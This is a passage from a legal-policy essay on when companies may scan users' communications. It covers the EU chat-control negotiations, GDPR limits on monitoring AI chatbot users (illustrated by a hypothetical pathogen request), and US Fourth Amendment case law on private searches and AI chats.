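EU governments agreed in late June to revive the exemption, according to *EU countries back reviving expired temporary rules on child sexual abuse material* (Tar, 2026). In July, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a political manoeuvre to get it through Parliament, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. *EU temporarily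 extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Euronews, 2026) names WhatsApp and Signal as exempt.

### The dispute over permanent rules

The Commission originally wanted to force companies to search everyone's messages, including encrypted ones. Neither Parliament nor the governments accepted this, but they disagree about what should replace it. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises the most detailed account of the governments' views, a German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026.

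| | Parliament | Most governments |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a search | A judge | The company |
| Whose messages | Specific users | Potentially all users |
| What the search may look for | Known material only | At least nine countries: known and new material, and grooming; several others: known and new material; some: known material only |

France and Hungary treat the inclusion of grooming as a red line. Other governments doubt the whole approach. In a statement in the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026), Italy objects to making the exemption permanent on the grounds that lawmakers limited its duration precisely because scanning is so invasive.

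The governments' own legal service agrees with the critics. Meister reports that it considers scanning communications without suspicion unlawful, and that it rejected a compromise in 2026 because this still involved a general search of messages between people. It saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. The governments doubt that Parliament's model is practical, since police can already use other powers against suspects. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) adds that they do not want fewer cases to be detected than voluntary scanning finds now.

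Negotiations on 29 September produced no agreement on private chats. One proposal was for companies to submit "search plans" describing their technology and safeguards against errors. These plans could target specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. Targeting part of a service is narrower than scanning every chat but still includes people whom nobody suspects.

Encryption is also in dispute again. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the governments' meetings, proposed in late November to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before it is encrypted.

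The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their mandate for the next negotiation, set for 8 December. Reuter, writing that afternoon, reported no outcome and thought a deal on 8 December was far from certain. One idea under discussion would combine voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders. Critics rejected it, saying it would give each side the other's surveillance powers. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption continues until April 2028.

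Critics whom Tsai quotes also question how voluntary the permanent scheme would be. They say the governments' 2025 text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scan, which would amount to induced monitoring. The president of the German Bar Association objects even to scanning that companies freely choose, arguing that volunteering does not make suspicionless mass surveillance lawful. This objection goes further than the ban on general monitoring orders, which does not cover voluntary checks, but it is consistent with Article 5(1), which also protects users from private eavesdroppers.

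### How well does the scanning work?

Child-protection groups want a lasting legal basis for detecting every form of online abuse, including grooming. Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, argues that protection fell behind the growing scale of abuse while governments spent three years negotiating. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators reached agreement "without delay".

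These groups have a good argument against searching only the messages of suspects. The police may never learn of a person who shares abuse images privately unless a company finds the images first. Detecting new images matters too, because a database of known material cannot reveal abuse that has only just begun. Spain told the other governments that civil-society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That example shows the scale of the problem, but it is weak evidence about private messages if volunteers could find the videos themselves.

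The evidence on errors is less favourable. According to German federal police figures, about half of the reports they received were irrelevant under criminal law, and each of these exposed somebody's private material to the police. The figure is not the software's error rate, because a report can also be irrelevant if the image is legal in Germany. It also combines different kinds of reports, so it cannot be used to measure how much worse the software performs on new images or text than on known images.

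The Commission's own evaluation gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate, according to a representative of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft cited by anoni.net. That is a serious gap after five years of experience. The Commission replies in part that legal uncertainty has kept some providers from scanning on a large scale. Reuter lists only five companies that scan under the exemption: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo.

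Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. In a 2021 paper, a group of security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Their objection would apply even if the software made few mistakes, because it concerns who can search a private device.

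### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Wherever Article 5(1) applies, a good reason is not enough to let an AI company scan communications. Messaging companies needed a special law even to scan for child sexual abuse, though few aims have broader support than protecting children. That exemption covers only child sexual abuse, so an AI company could not rely on it to search group chats for weapons requests. The company would need every member's consent or a new law, which would probably be slow to pass given the five years of dispute over the child-protection rules.

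Grooming detection resembles AI misuse detection more closely than image matching does. The software has to judge an adult's intent from a series of messages that may look ordinary on their own, much as a classifier has to judge the pathogen user's questions. A modern AI classifier would have difficulty meeting the 2021 condition on text, which prohibited working out the substance of a conversation, because a language model does this to distinguish a novelist from an attacker.

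The track record of image matching is weak evidence of how accurately a classifier would find dangerous prompts. A known abuse image is evidence of a crime against a real child, whoever sends it, whereas a question about how viruses spread is usually lawful. The track record is much more relevant when an AI company checks uploaded images for known abuse material, because the task is the same.

AI models can also refuse to help, which is milder than scanning and is not an option for messaging services. But an AI company must process a prompt to answer it, so it learns less from an automated check than a messaging service learns from scanning a message it would otherwise only carry. That argument supports filtering at the moment of answering, but not storing the conversation or showing it to a reviewer.

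AI providers will find it harder to show that monitoring is useful. Abuse material is common enough for companies and police to count reports, yet the Commission still could not establish whether scanning for it was proportionate. Serious attempts to build a biological weapon are so rare that a provider might go years without a confirmed case. It would have to rely on tests and individual investigations such as Anthropic's, which can show that detection is possible but not how often it prevents harm.

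An assistant that runs on a company's ordinary servers needs to receive messages in readable form, so encrypting them in transit does not hide them from the company. It is unclear whether a message to such an assistant inside an encrypted app falls under the exclusion in Regulation 2026/1881. If it does not, part of an encrypted group chat could lose its legal protection against scanning when someone adds an assistant.

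## When may a company in Europe monitor its AI users by choice?

The rules on the secrecy of communications probably do not protect a conversation with a standalone chatbot, so the GDPR is the main limit on a company that scans its users' chats by choice. The GDPR does not prohibit such scanning, but it requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. The company can probably find one for an automated filter with limited human review. The GDPR's separate rules on sensitive data are much harder to satisfy, and no court has decided how they apply to safety monitoring.

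### Who is responsible for the monitoring?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is the controller for both answering and monitoring.

Suppose instead that the pathogen user types the question into a research app that a small software firm built on a large AI company's model. The firm decides what the app is for, so it is the controller for the conversation, and the AI company is its processor when it generates the answer. But if the AI company also scans the prompt for breaches of its own usage policy and decides how long to keep the prompt, it is processing the data for its own purpose. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, the company is a controller for that part, even if its contract with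 the firm calls it a processor.

The software firm may share responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By analogy, the software firm would have to tell users that their prompts go to a company that scans them, and would need a legal ground for sending them. It would not be responsible for a ban that the AI company imposed on its own.

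### The choice of legal ground

Consent is a poor basis for detecting misuse, because an attacker would refuse it. The contract with the user is also a weak basis, because it justifies only the processing a company needs to deliver its main service, and a chatbot can answer questions without a safety team storing them. That leaves the protection of vital interests, compliance with a legal obligation, and legitimate interests.

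The Court of Justice examined all of these grounds in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority had forbidden Facebook to combine its users' data with data about their visits to other websites and apps without their consent. Meta argued that it did not need consent, citing reasons that included personalised advertising, network security and helping the police.

The Court held that a commercial social network cannot rely on the protection of life to justify processing data as a general precaution. The vital-interests basis might therefore cover using a chat in which a reviewer has found a specific plan to kill someone, but not the scan that found the chat.

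The Court also held that a private company does not, in principle, have a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent or detect crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. Recital 50 of the GDPR is more permissive about reporting individual threats, so the ruling does not rule out every report. But an AI company should explain its scanning as a way to prevent its own product from helping someone build a weapon, which is a better justification than looking for criminals because it concerns the product the company sells. Article 6 also lets the company rely on the interests of third parties, who here include the potential victims.

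#### Can a voluntary code create a legal obligation?

A legal obligation would be an easier legal basis to rely on, because the company would not have to weigh its interests against the user's. But under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the obligation must come from EU or national law, so the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice does not qualify.

The Article 29 Working Party, the body of data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), considered a similar case in its *Opinion 06/2014*. It wrote that an internet provider cannot rely on a legal obligation if it decides to monitor its users to combat illegal downloading without a clear and specific duty to do so. The opinion interpreted an older directive, but the GDPR uses almost the same words.

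A provider could argue that it scans to meet its duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to reduce systemic risks. But Article 55 leaves the method to the provider, and according to the Working Party, the law must be clear about the processing it requires and must not leave the company too much discretion. The Working Party added that a binding decision by an authority can make a general duty specific enough. If the AI Office ordered a provider to filter biology requests, the provider might therefore have the legal obligation it needs, although the order could be unlawful for other reasons, such as the ban on general monitoring.

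Providers of image generators have a better argument for monitoring users, because the AI Act's new ban on intimate images requires safeguards against misuse. But the Act lets providers choose which safeguards to use.

#### Legitimate interests

Legitimate interests are therefore the most plausible ground. To rely on them, the company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people affected must not outweigh it.

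The EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied this test to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024*. An interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely described, and real rather than speculative. The board's examples include developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. These examples show that regulators accept security as a legitimate aim for a private company, though neither is the same as reading chats for signs of a biological attack.

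The board took a similar position on platforms that voluntarily look for illegal content under Article 7 of the DSA. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025), the board's draft guidelines of September 2025 recommended legitimate interests as the legal ground and added duties of transparency and accuracy. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay* reports that the board adopted the final version on 17 September 2026. The guidelines cover intermediary services, but an AI company outside the DSA would face the same questions under the GDPR.

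Monitoring schemes are most likely to fail the test on necessity. In the Meta case, the Court held that processing must be strictly necessary, meaning that the company could not reasonably achieve its aim as effectively with less intrusion on people's rights. The Court also doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could outweigh its users' interests.

The earlier case of *TK v Asociaţia de Proprietari* (2019) shows how a security measure can be justified. The owners of a Bucharest block of flats had installed cameras in the shared areas after burglaries and vandalism, and a resident objected. The Court accepted that the owners had a real interest, and noted that the intercom and magnetic entry cards they had already tried had not worked well enough. It also expected them to consider limits, such as filming only at night. An AI company would likewise need to show that refusal training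 and restricted access had not solved the problem.

### Sensitive data in ordinary chats

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions, sex life and similar matters, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not among them. In the Meta case, the Court held that when a company collects mixed data as a block and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, whether or not the company wanted that item.

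Chats are mixed sets of this kind. If the pathogen user mentions having asthma, a classifier that looks only for dangerous biology still processes the words about asthma. On a strict reading, the company needs an exception before it can check the message.

A company could ask every user for explicit consent. But consent must be freely given, so the company would struggle to make it a condition of using the chatbot, and it could not rely on consent to monitor those who refused. A user's consent also does not cover other people whose information the user enters, such as a sick relative or a customer whose letter the user pastes into the chat.

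Another exception covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest, which could well include preventing an epidemic. It requires a law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. The AI Act has such a provision for correcting bias in AI systems but none for finding misuse. This suggests that the legislators did not intend Article 55 to be the law that this exception requires.

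A third argument comes from *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), which concerned links in Google's search results to pages about people's politics, religion and criminal proceedings. The Court applied the prohibition to Google only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google did not have to check every page before listing it, but had to respond when someone asked it to remove a link. An AI company could argue that it also cannot know in advance what people will type. The analogy is imperfect because the company chooses to run an extra check on text it already holds. *Russmedia* also weakens the argument, because the Court required a marketplace to identify sensitive data in advance.

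Still, this is the most realistic defence of a filter that immediately discards harmless results. A court that rejected it would have trouble explaining how a chatbot may lawfully answer a medical question. The defence becomes weaker with each further step in processing the data, and would hardly justify letting a reviewer read a stored conversation about someone's depression. The EDPB's 2024 opinion does not resolve the problem because it leaves sensitive data aside.

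### Records of suspected crimes

Article 10 allows a company to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law allows it and provides safeguards. In the Google case, the Court applied this rule to information about criminal proceedings even where no court had established guilt.

It is unclear whether a private suspicion also counts. A classifier score for "biology risk" probably does not, since most of the questions it flags are lawful. A reviewer's note that a user "appears to be planning an attack" comes much closer to counting, and so does a list of banned users that AI companies share with one another.

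National laws differ on when a company may process data about offences. Dutch law, for example, lets a company process data about offences that it expects someone to commit against the company or its staff. That would help a provider whose systems a user is trying to hack, but not one whose user threatens the public. To reduce the legal risk, a provider could record what the user did and which rule the user broke, without naming a crime.

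### Automatic bans

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Blocking one answer would rarely be serious enough, but closing an account might be, particularly for a developer whose business depends on the model. Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in the drivers' favour because the involvement of Uber's staff had been little more than symbolic.

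A ban may still count as an automated decision even if a human reviews it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If reviewers ban nearly every user a classifier flags, a court could treat the classifier's score as an automated decision too.

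Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company could argue that it cannot fulfil its contracts with millions of users unless software closes abusive accounts quickly. The argument is plausible for a wave of spam accounts created within an hour, but less so for about 1,000 biology flags a day, which some 30 people could review. Even where an exception applies, the user must be able to reach a person, explain the situation and contest the ban. A cautious provider would suspend the account automatically and have a reviewer decide within a few days whether to close it.

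### What users can demand

When a company collects users' data, it must tell them about the monitoring and name the legitimate interest it relies on. In *Mousse* (2025), the Court held that a company cannot rely on a legitimate interest that it did not disclose to its customers when it collected their data. A privacy notice that mentions only "safety and security" may therefore be too vague to support reading chats for biological threats. People whose letters end up in an AI agent's log also have a right to this information, although the company need not contact each of them if that would take disproportionate effort.

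Users can request a copy of their data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court treated an examiner's comments on an exam paper as the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, a classifier's score and a reviewer's notes are personal data of the user they assess. Companies worry that attackers would use these disclosures to learn how to avoid detection. The GDPR lets a company withhold information if disclosing it would harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, but the company cannot refuse everything on that ground.

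The user can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. If the company considers part of this explanation secret, it must show that part to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An AI provider could tell a banned user that the ban resulted from several questions about making a virus more transmissible, and show the exact threshold only to a judge.

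Users may object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the user's interests. It would probably have such grounds for continuing to run a filter, since an attacker could otherwise avoid the filter by objecting. Keeping the chats of a vaccine researcher whom a reviewer has already cleared would be harder to justify. That researcher could also demand erasure, because the company no longer needs the chats for the purpose it kept them for.

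### How much may the company keep?

Article 5 limits storage through both data minimisation and storage limitation, which restricts how long a company may hold data in a form that identifies people. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault, then forgot to delete the copy. The Court held that the provider could not keep the copy for longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors.

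The table applies these principles to the invented service with 100 million conversations a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the two-stage system described earlier.

| What the company keeps | Conversations held at any time | Dangerous ones among them | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats for 30 days | 3 billion | 300 | Very hard to justify for misuse detection alone |
| Everything the classifier flags, for two years | 73 million | About 7,000 | Hard to justify, because nearly all flags are false |
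| Only what the second stage also flags, for two years | About 736,000 | About 6,200 | Defensible until a reviewer decides; afterwards only for confirmed cases |
| Classifier scores without the text | Depends on which scores it keeps | Nobody can check | Less intrusive, but still needs a purpose and a time limit |

Keeping all chats would help a company investigate an attack that it learns of weeks later, and identify users who split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. But it would also create an archive of everyone's private conversations, which can leak. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. A company may store chat history for the many users who want it, but using that history for safety investigations is a separate purpose that needs its own justification.

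A company can justify keeping classifier scores linked to an account long enough to notice a pattern across several weeks. Keeping them for years after deleting the conversations, as Anthropic's terms allow, is hard to reconcile with the duty to keep personal data accurate. Scores that the company can no longer connect to anyone, such as daily totals, fall outside the GDPR.

### An assessment for the pathogen example

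If the same company wants to scan chats for requests like the pathogen user's, it has to write down its reasoning before it starts, partly because it must be able to prove compliance. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), the EDPB's draft guidelines call for a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people affected, for high-risk activities such as voluntary investigations.

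The company should start with a narrow purpose, such as "preventing people from using the model to make pathogens more transmissible or deadly." A regulator can work out from that purpose which data the company needs, whereas "keeping the service safe" would cover almost anything. If the company also wants to train new models on the flagged chats, it must assess that purpose separately.

The company then has to show that its interest is real. Laboratory tests in which the model gave useful help with dangerous experiments would be good evidence, as would earlier incidents such as the chikungunya application that Anthropic blocked. A general fear of AI would not be enough. If the tests showed that the model could provide no useful information about pathogens, the company would have little reason to scan for requests about them.

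The company should assess separately whether each step is necessary. It should begin by training the model to refuse harmful requests, which does not require anyone to read chats. If testers can get around this training with jailbreaks, an automatic filter on nearly all traffic adds protection. The company could still narrow the filtering by using a simple check to pick out conversations about biology and sending only these to a more probing classifier. It could also offer the riskiest functions only to vetted laboratories and scan other traffic less.

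Human review is harder to justify, and the company should limit it to the roughly 1,000 conversations a day that the second stage also flags. The reviewer should see the flagged exchange first and open earlier chats only if it leaves a serious doubt. In the case of the pathogen user, the reviewer might be able to decide from two or three questions about laboratory methods, without reading about the user's marriage.

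The last step is to weigh the interests for and against monitoring. Monitoring could prevent deaths from an attack, but this benefit must be discounted by the chance that the user would have failed anyway or found the same help elsewhere. Monitoring also intrudes on every user's privacy, lets a stranger read the chats of 1,000 innocent people a day, and deters people who fear a ban from asking about infectious diseases. The balance also depends on what users expect. Users whom the company has clearly informed can expect an automatic safety filter, but few expect one odd question to expose a year of conversations.

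With these safeguards, the company would have a good case for the filter and a reasonable one for the review:

- It discards the results for unflagged chats immediately.
- Reviewers do not see the user's name unless they confirm a threat.
- They decide within days, and the company deletes the chats they clear.
- A different person hears appeals against bans.
- The company regularly measures its error rate, including for researchers and for users writing in less common languages, and switches the filter off if it does not work.

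The same assessment would not justify opening the full history of every flagged account or keeping all chats in case they become useful. The company also needs a separate exception under Article 9 for the sensitive data in the chats.

### What became of the Italian case against OpenAI

European regulators have hardly tested any of this. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 data breach to it, failing to identify a legal ground for training its models, informing people poorly, and having no system to check users' ages. It did not complain that OpenAI monitored users for misuse, and it wanted the company to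 do more to check their ages.

A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these accusations. Under the GDPR, the lead authority for a company's cross-border processing is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. According to the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland because the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open.

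*Establish, Then Escape*, an analysis by scholars of the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, criticises the ruling. It notes that the alleged breaches took place before OpenAI had any EU establishment, and doubts that the Irish authority can punish them either. If it cannot, a company might escape fines for its launch period by opening an EU office before regulators finish their case. This gap matters less for OpenAI's current monitoring, over which Ireland clearly has authority. The case gives no guidance on the legal grounds for monitoring, but it suggests that the Irish authority will probably rule on them first. Users can also sue the company in their own country without waiting for a regulator.

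### Would the Digital Omnibus change the result?

The EU is negotiating changes to several of these rules. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, separately from the changes to the AI Act that are already in force. EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. The rules will not change until Parliament and the governments reach a deal.

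The most contested proposal is a new Article 88bis of the GDPR. It would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The article would probably cover monitoring for misuse, since that is arguably part of operating an AI system. In April, EU governments still opposed such a provision, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

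The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that under Article 88bis the interests of AI companies would generally override people's rights. It adds that the safeguards in the text, such as the right to object, already apply. noyb is right about the safeguards, but its first objection goes too far, because Article 88bis refers to the existing ground of legitimate interests, which, as Cornelißen notes, includes the balancing test. For the pathogen filter, Article 88bis would make it easier to show a legitimate interest, which is already the easiest part of the test. The company would still have to show that it needs each step.

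*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that the governments' first draft dropped the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. Those changes could have made automatic bans easier to defend. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* confirms that the governments also kept the definition of personal data. A company therefore could not avoid the GDPR simply by replacing account names with codes. A new provision on such pseudonymised data could still help outside researchers who cannot identify anyone.

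The proposed changes to the ePrivacy Directive mainly concern cookies, but one could affect AI agents that run on a user's computer. Under the governments' text, a company would no longer need consent to read information on a device when doing so is necessary for the technical security of the service or the device. A provider could use this exception to check whether an agent has been deleting files or disabling security software. The exception would not easily cover a search of the user's documents for weapons plans, because such plans threaten other people rather than the device. EU countries would have two years to put the exception into national law.

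Only a change to Article 9 would remove the main obstacle to voluntary monitoring. The governments want to allow sensitive data that end up in training data incidentally. Companies could not collect such data on purpose and would have to delete any they find or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers. This exception could help a company train a classifier on old chats, but it does not clearly permit running the classifier on new ones. If Parliament and the governments extended the exception to safety filters that delete harmless results immediately, a company could scan ordinary chats without arguing that Article 9 does not fully apply to it.

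## When does monitoring AI users become a government search in US law?

A company that scans its users' chats for its own reasons needs a legal ground under the GDPR in Europe, but in the United States the Fourth Amendment does not apply to it. A US court therefore first asks whether the company searched on the government's behalf. The court considers the user's expectation of privacy and the need for a warrant only if the company did. The closest precedents concern email, cloud storage and phone records, not AI.

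### When a company searches for itself

Most of the case law involves child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online provider to report such material as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that makes them available to the police. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and up to $1 million for a later one. But the section does not require a provider to monitor its users or their communications.

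Carsten Rosenow, who used Yahoo and Facebook to arrange the sexual abuse of children in the Philippines, argued that the two companies had acted as government agents when they searched his accounts. Yahoo began investigating in 2014, after a money-transfer company reported ten suspicious accounts. Yahoo met the FBI several times and kept searching because it feared that the authorities had missed much of the trade. Facebook searched after an FBI agent sent it a subpoena for basic account details. The subpoena mentioned child safety, and Facebook's policy was to review any account named in such a request. The agent had not known about the policy, but because of it she received material that she could otherwise have obtained only with a warrant.

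In *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the conviction. "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching," the judges wrote. They asked whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or to further its own ends. The government's knowledge of a search was not enough unless it also actively took part in the search or encouraged it, and both companies had business reasons to remove abuse from their services. Judge Susan Graber dissented about Yahoo because she considered its motives intertwined with criminal enforcement.

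A company's motive could matter a lot for AI monitoring. In the Ninth Circuit, wanting to prevent crime does not by itself count as an independent motive. The court had earlier ruled against the government in a case where a hotel owner searched a guest's room only to help the police prove drug dealing. An AI company that scans the pathogen user's chats to stop its own model from helping with a weapon has a reason of its own. If it closed the account and then kept searching old chats to build a case for the FBI, it would look more like the hotel owner.

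The Facebook search also suggests how monitoring AI users could become a government search. If the police learned that a certain kind of subpoena makes an AI company search a user's whole chat history, and sent subpoenas for that purpose, the user would have a much stronger argument than Rosenow did.

### How official encouragement changes a private search

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol testing by private railroads. The rules required tests after major accidents and merely permitted them in some other situations. The Court held that even the optional tests were subject to the Fourth Amendment. As the Ninth Circuit explains, several features of the rules led to that result:

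- They authorised the tests and overrode conflicting state laws and union agreements.
- A railroad could not sign away its right to test.
- Workers could not refuse.
- Railroads had to report certain results to the government.

Rosenow's comparison with the railroads failed partly because Yahoo and Facebook were free to promise their users never to search. Three other appeals courts had already rejected the comparison.

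An American law that induced AI monitoring could easily end up closer to *Skinner*. If Congress overrode state privacy laws that hinder scanning, forbade AI companies to promise customers that they would not scan, and required them to share what they found, the government's preference for scanning would be plain even if no clause ordered it. Protection from lawsuits would probably not be enough by itself to make scanning a government search, since the Stored Communications Act already exempts providers that search their own servers, and the Ninth Circuit did not regard this as encouragement. California's SB 53 also looks safe on this point, because it lets developers decide whether their safety frameworks include scanning.

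A government search can still be lawful. The Court upheld the warrantless railroad tests because railroad safety was a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. It refused to apply that exception in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001). In that case, a public hospital tested pregnant women for drugs under a policy that the police had helped develop, and used the threat of arrest to push the women into treatment.

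### What the police may read after a flag

When a private party has already searched something, the police may generally repeat the search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. In *United States v. Ackerman*, AOL's software flagged one of an email's four attachments. Nobody at AOL opened the file, but NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in a 2016 opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, treated NCMEC as governmental and, as Courthouse News reported, found that its search had gone further than AOL's.

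In *United States v. Luke Wilson*, a Ninth Circuit case, Google's software matched the hashes (digital fingerprints) of four email attachments to those of known abuse images. An officer opened the attachments without a warrant, although nobody at Google had looked at them. The court found a "large gap" between Google's report and what the officer learned, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment*.

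Appeals courts disagree about whether a hash match is a private search that police may repeat without a warrant. The case digest *CA11* reports that the Eleventh Circuit has joined the Fifth and Sixth in holding that it is, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant. The Fourth Circuit reasoned in March 2026 that a user who knows Google might look at a file does not therefore expect the government to look (*Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split* (2026)). Wisconsin's highest court accepts hash matches, and in June the state urged the Supreme Court not to review a similar case about Snapchat (Mealey's, *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026)).

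An AI misuse classifier would probably fail under either approach if the police relied on its flag alone. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits stressed the "near-perfect accuracy" of hash matching, which means the police learn nothing new by opening the file. A classifier predicts whether a text that nobody has seen before involves misuse. In the earlier invented example, only about one flag in 118 was correct even after a second automated check.

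The flag might not justify a warrant either. In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit thought a hash match may well establish probable cause, which requires a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. A flag that is nearly always wrong hardly meets that standard. Once a reviewer at the company has read the chat, however, the police may read the same passages, and the reviewer's description could support a warrant for the rest. Human review, which European courts demand as a protection against false positives, therefore also lets US police see more.

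Park (2025), in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts should adopt the stricter view for all automated searches for crime, not only for child abuse material. That makes particular sense for AI chats, where the words that trigger a flag are usually legal.

### Do users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in AI chats?

For decades, the third-party doctrine would have suggested that chatbot users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their conversations, because they voluntarily share them with a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no such expectation in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had revealed them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials.

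The Sixth Circuit departed from this line in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), which held that the police need a warrant to obtain emails from a provider, even though the Stored Communications Act allowed access without one. Carlson (2026) notes that every other constitutional challenge to the Act failed in the federal appeals courts before 2018. That year, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. These records were far more revealing than bank slips, and nobody can take part in modern life without generating them.

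The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, the police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been nearby. Google supplied anonymous location data on 19 users, then more on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six of the nine justices rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service.

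Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion held that the amount of information does not matter once the Fourth Amendment applies. It also rejected the argument that users had chosen to share their data. Nearly everything on a smartphone requires opting in to something, and people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The opinion compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even on Google's servers.

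Chat histories fit that description well. Users write them, return to them and can delete them, and they often contain more intimate information than a map of someone's movements. A prosecutor would reply that the ruling decided only the status of location data. The prosecutor would add that an AI company's model reads and answers prompts, whereas an email provider carries messages to someone else. In that respect the AI company resembles the bank in *Miller*, which was a party to its customer's business. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in his dissent about Google, which used the location data for advertising, but he did not persuade the majority.

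Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He considered the data Chatrie's property, partly because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it and because Google's terms called it "your" information. Many chatbot users have similar control over their chats. The reasoning of six justices therefore favours protecting them, and a court would probably require a warrant for their content, though the Supreme Court has not said so.

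Some courts have been less protective. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon's comparison of the case with *Chatrie*. A question to a chatbot can look much like a search query, but the court decided *Kurtz* before the Supreme Court rejected the argument from choice.

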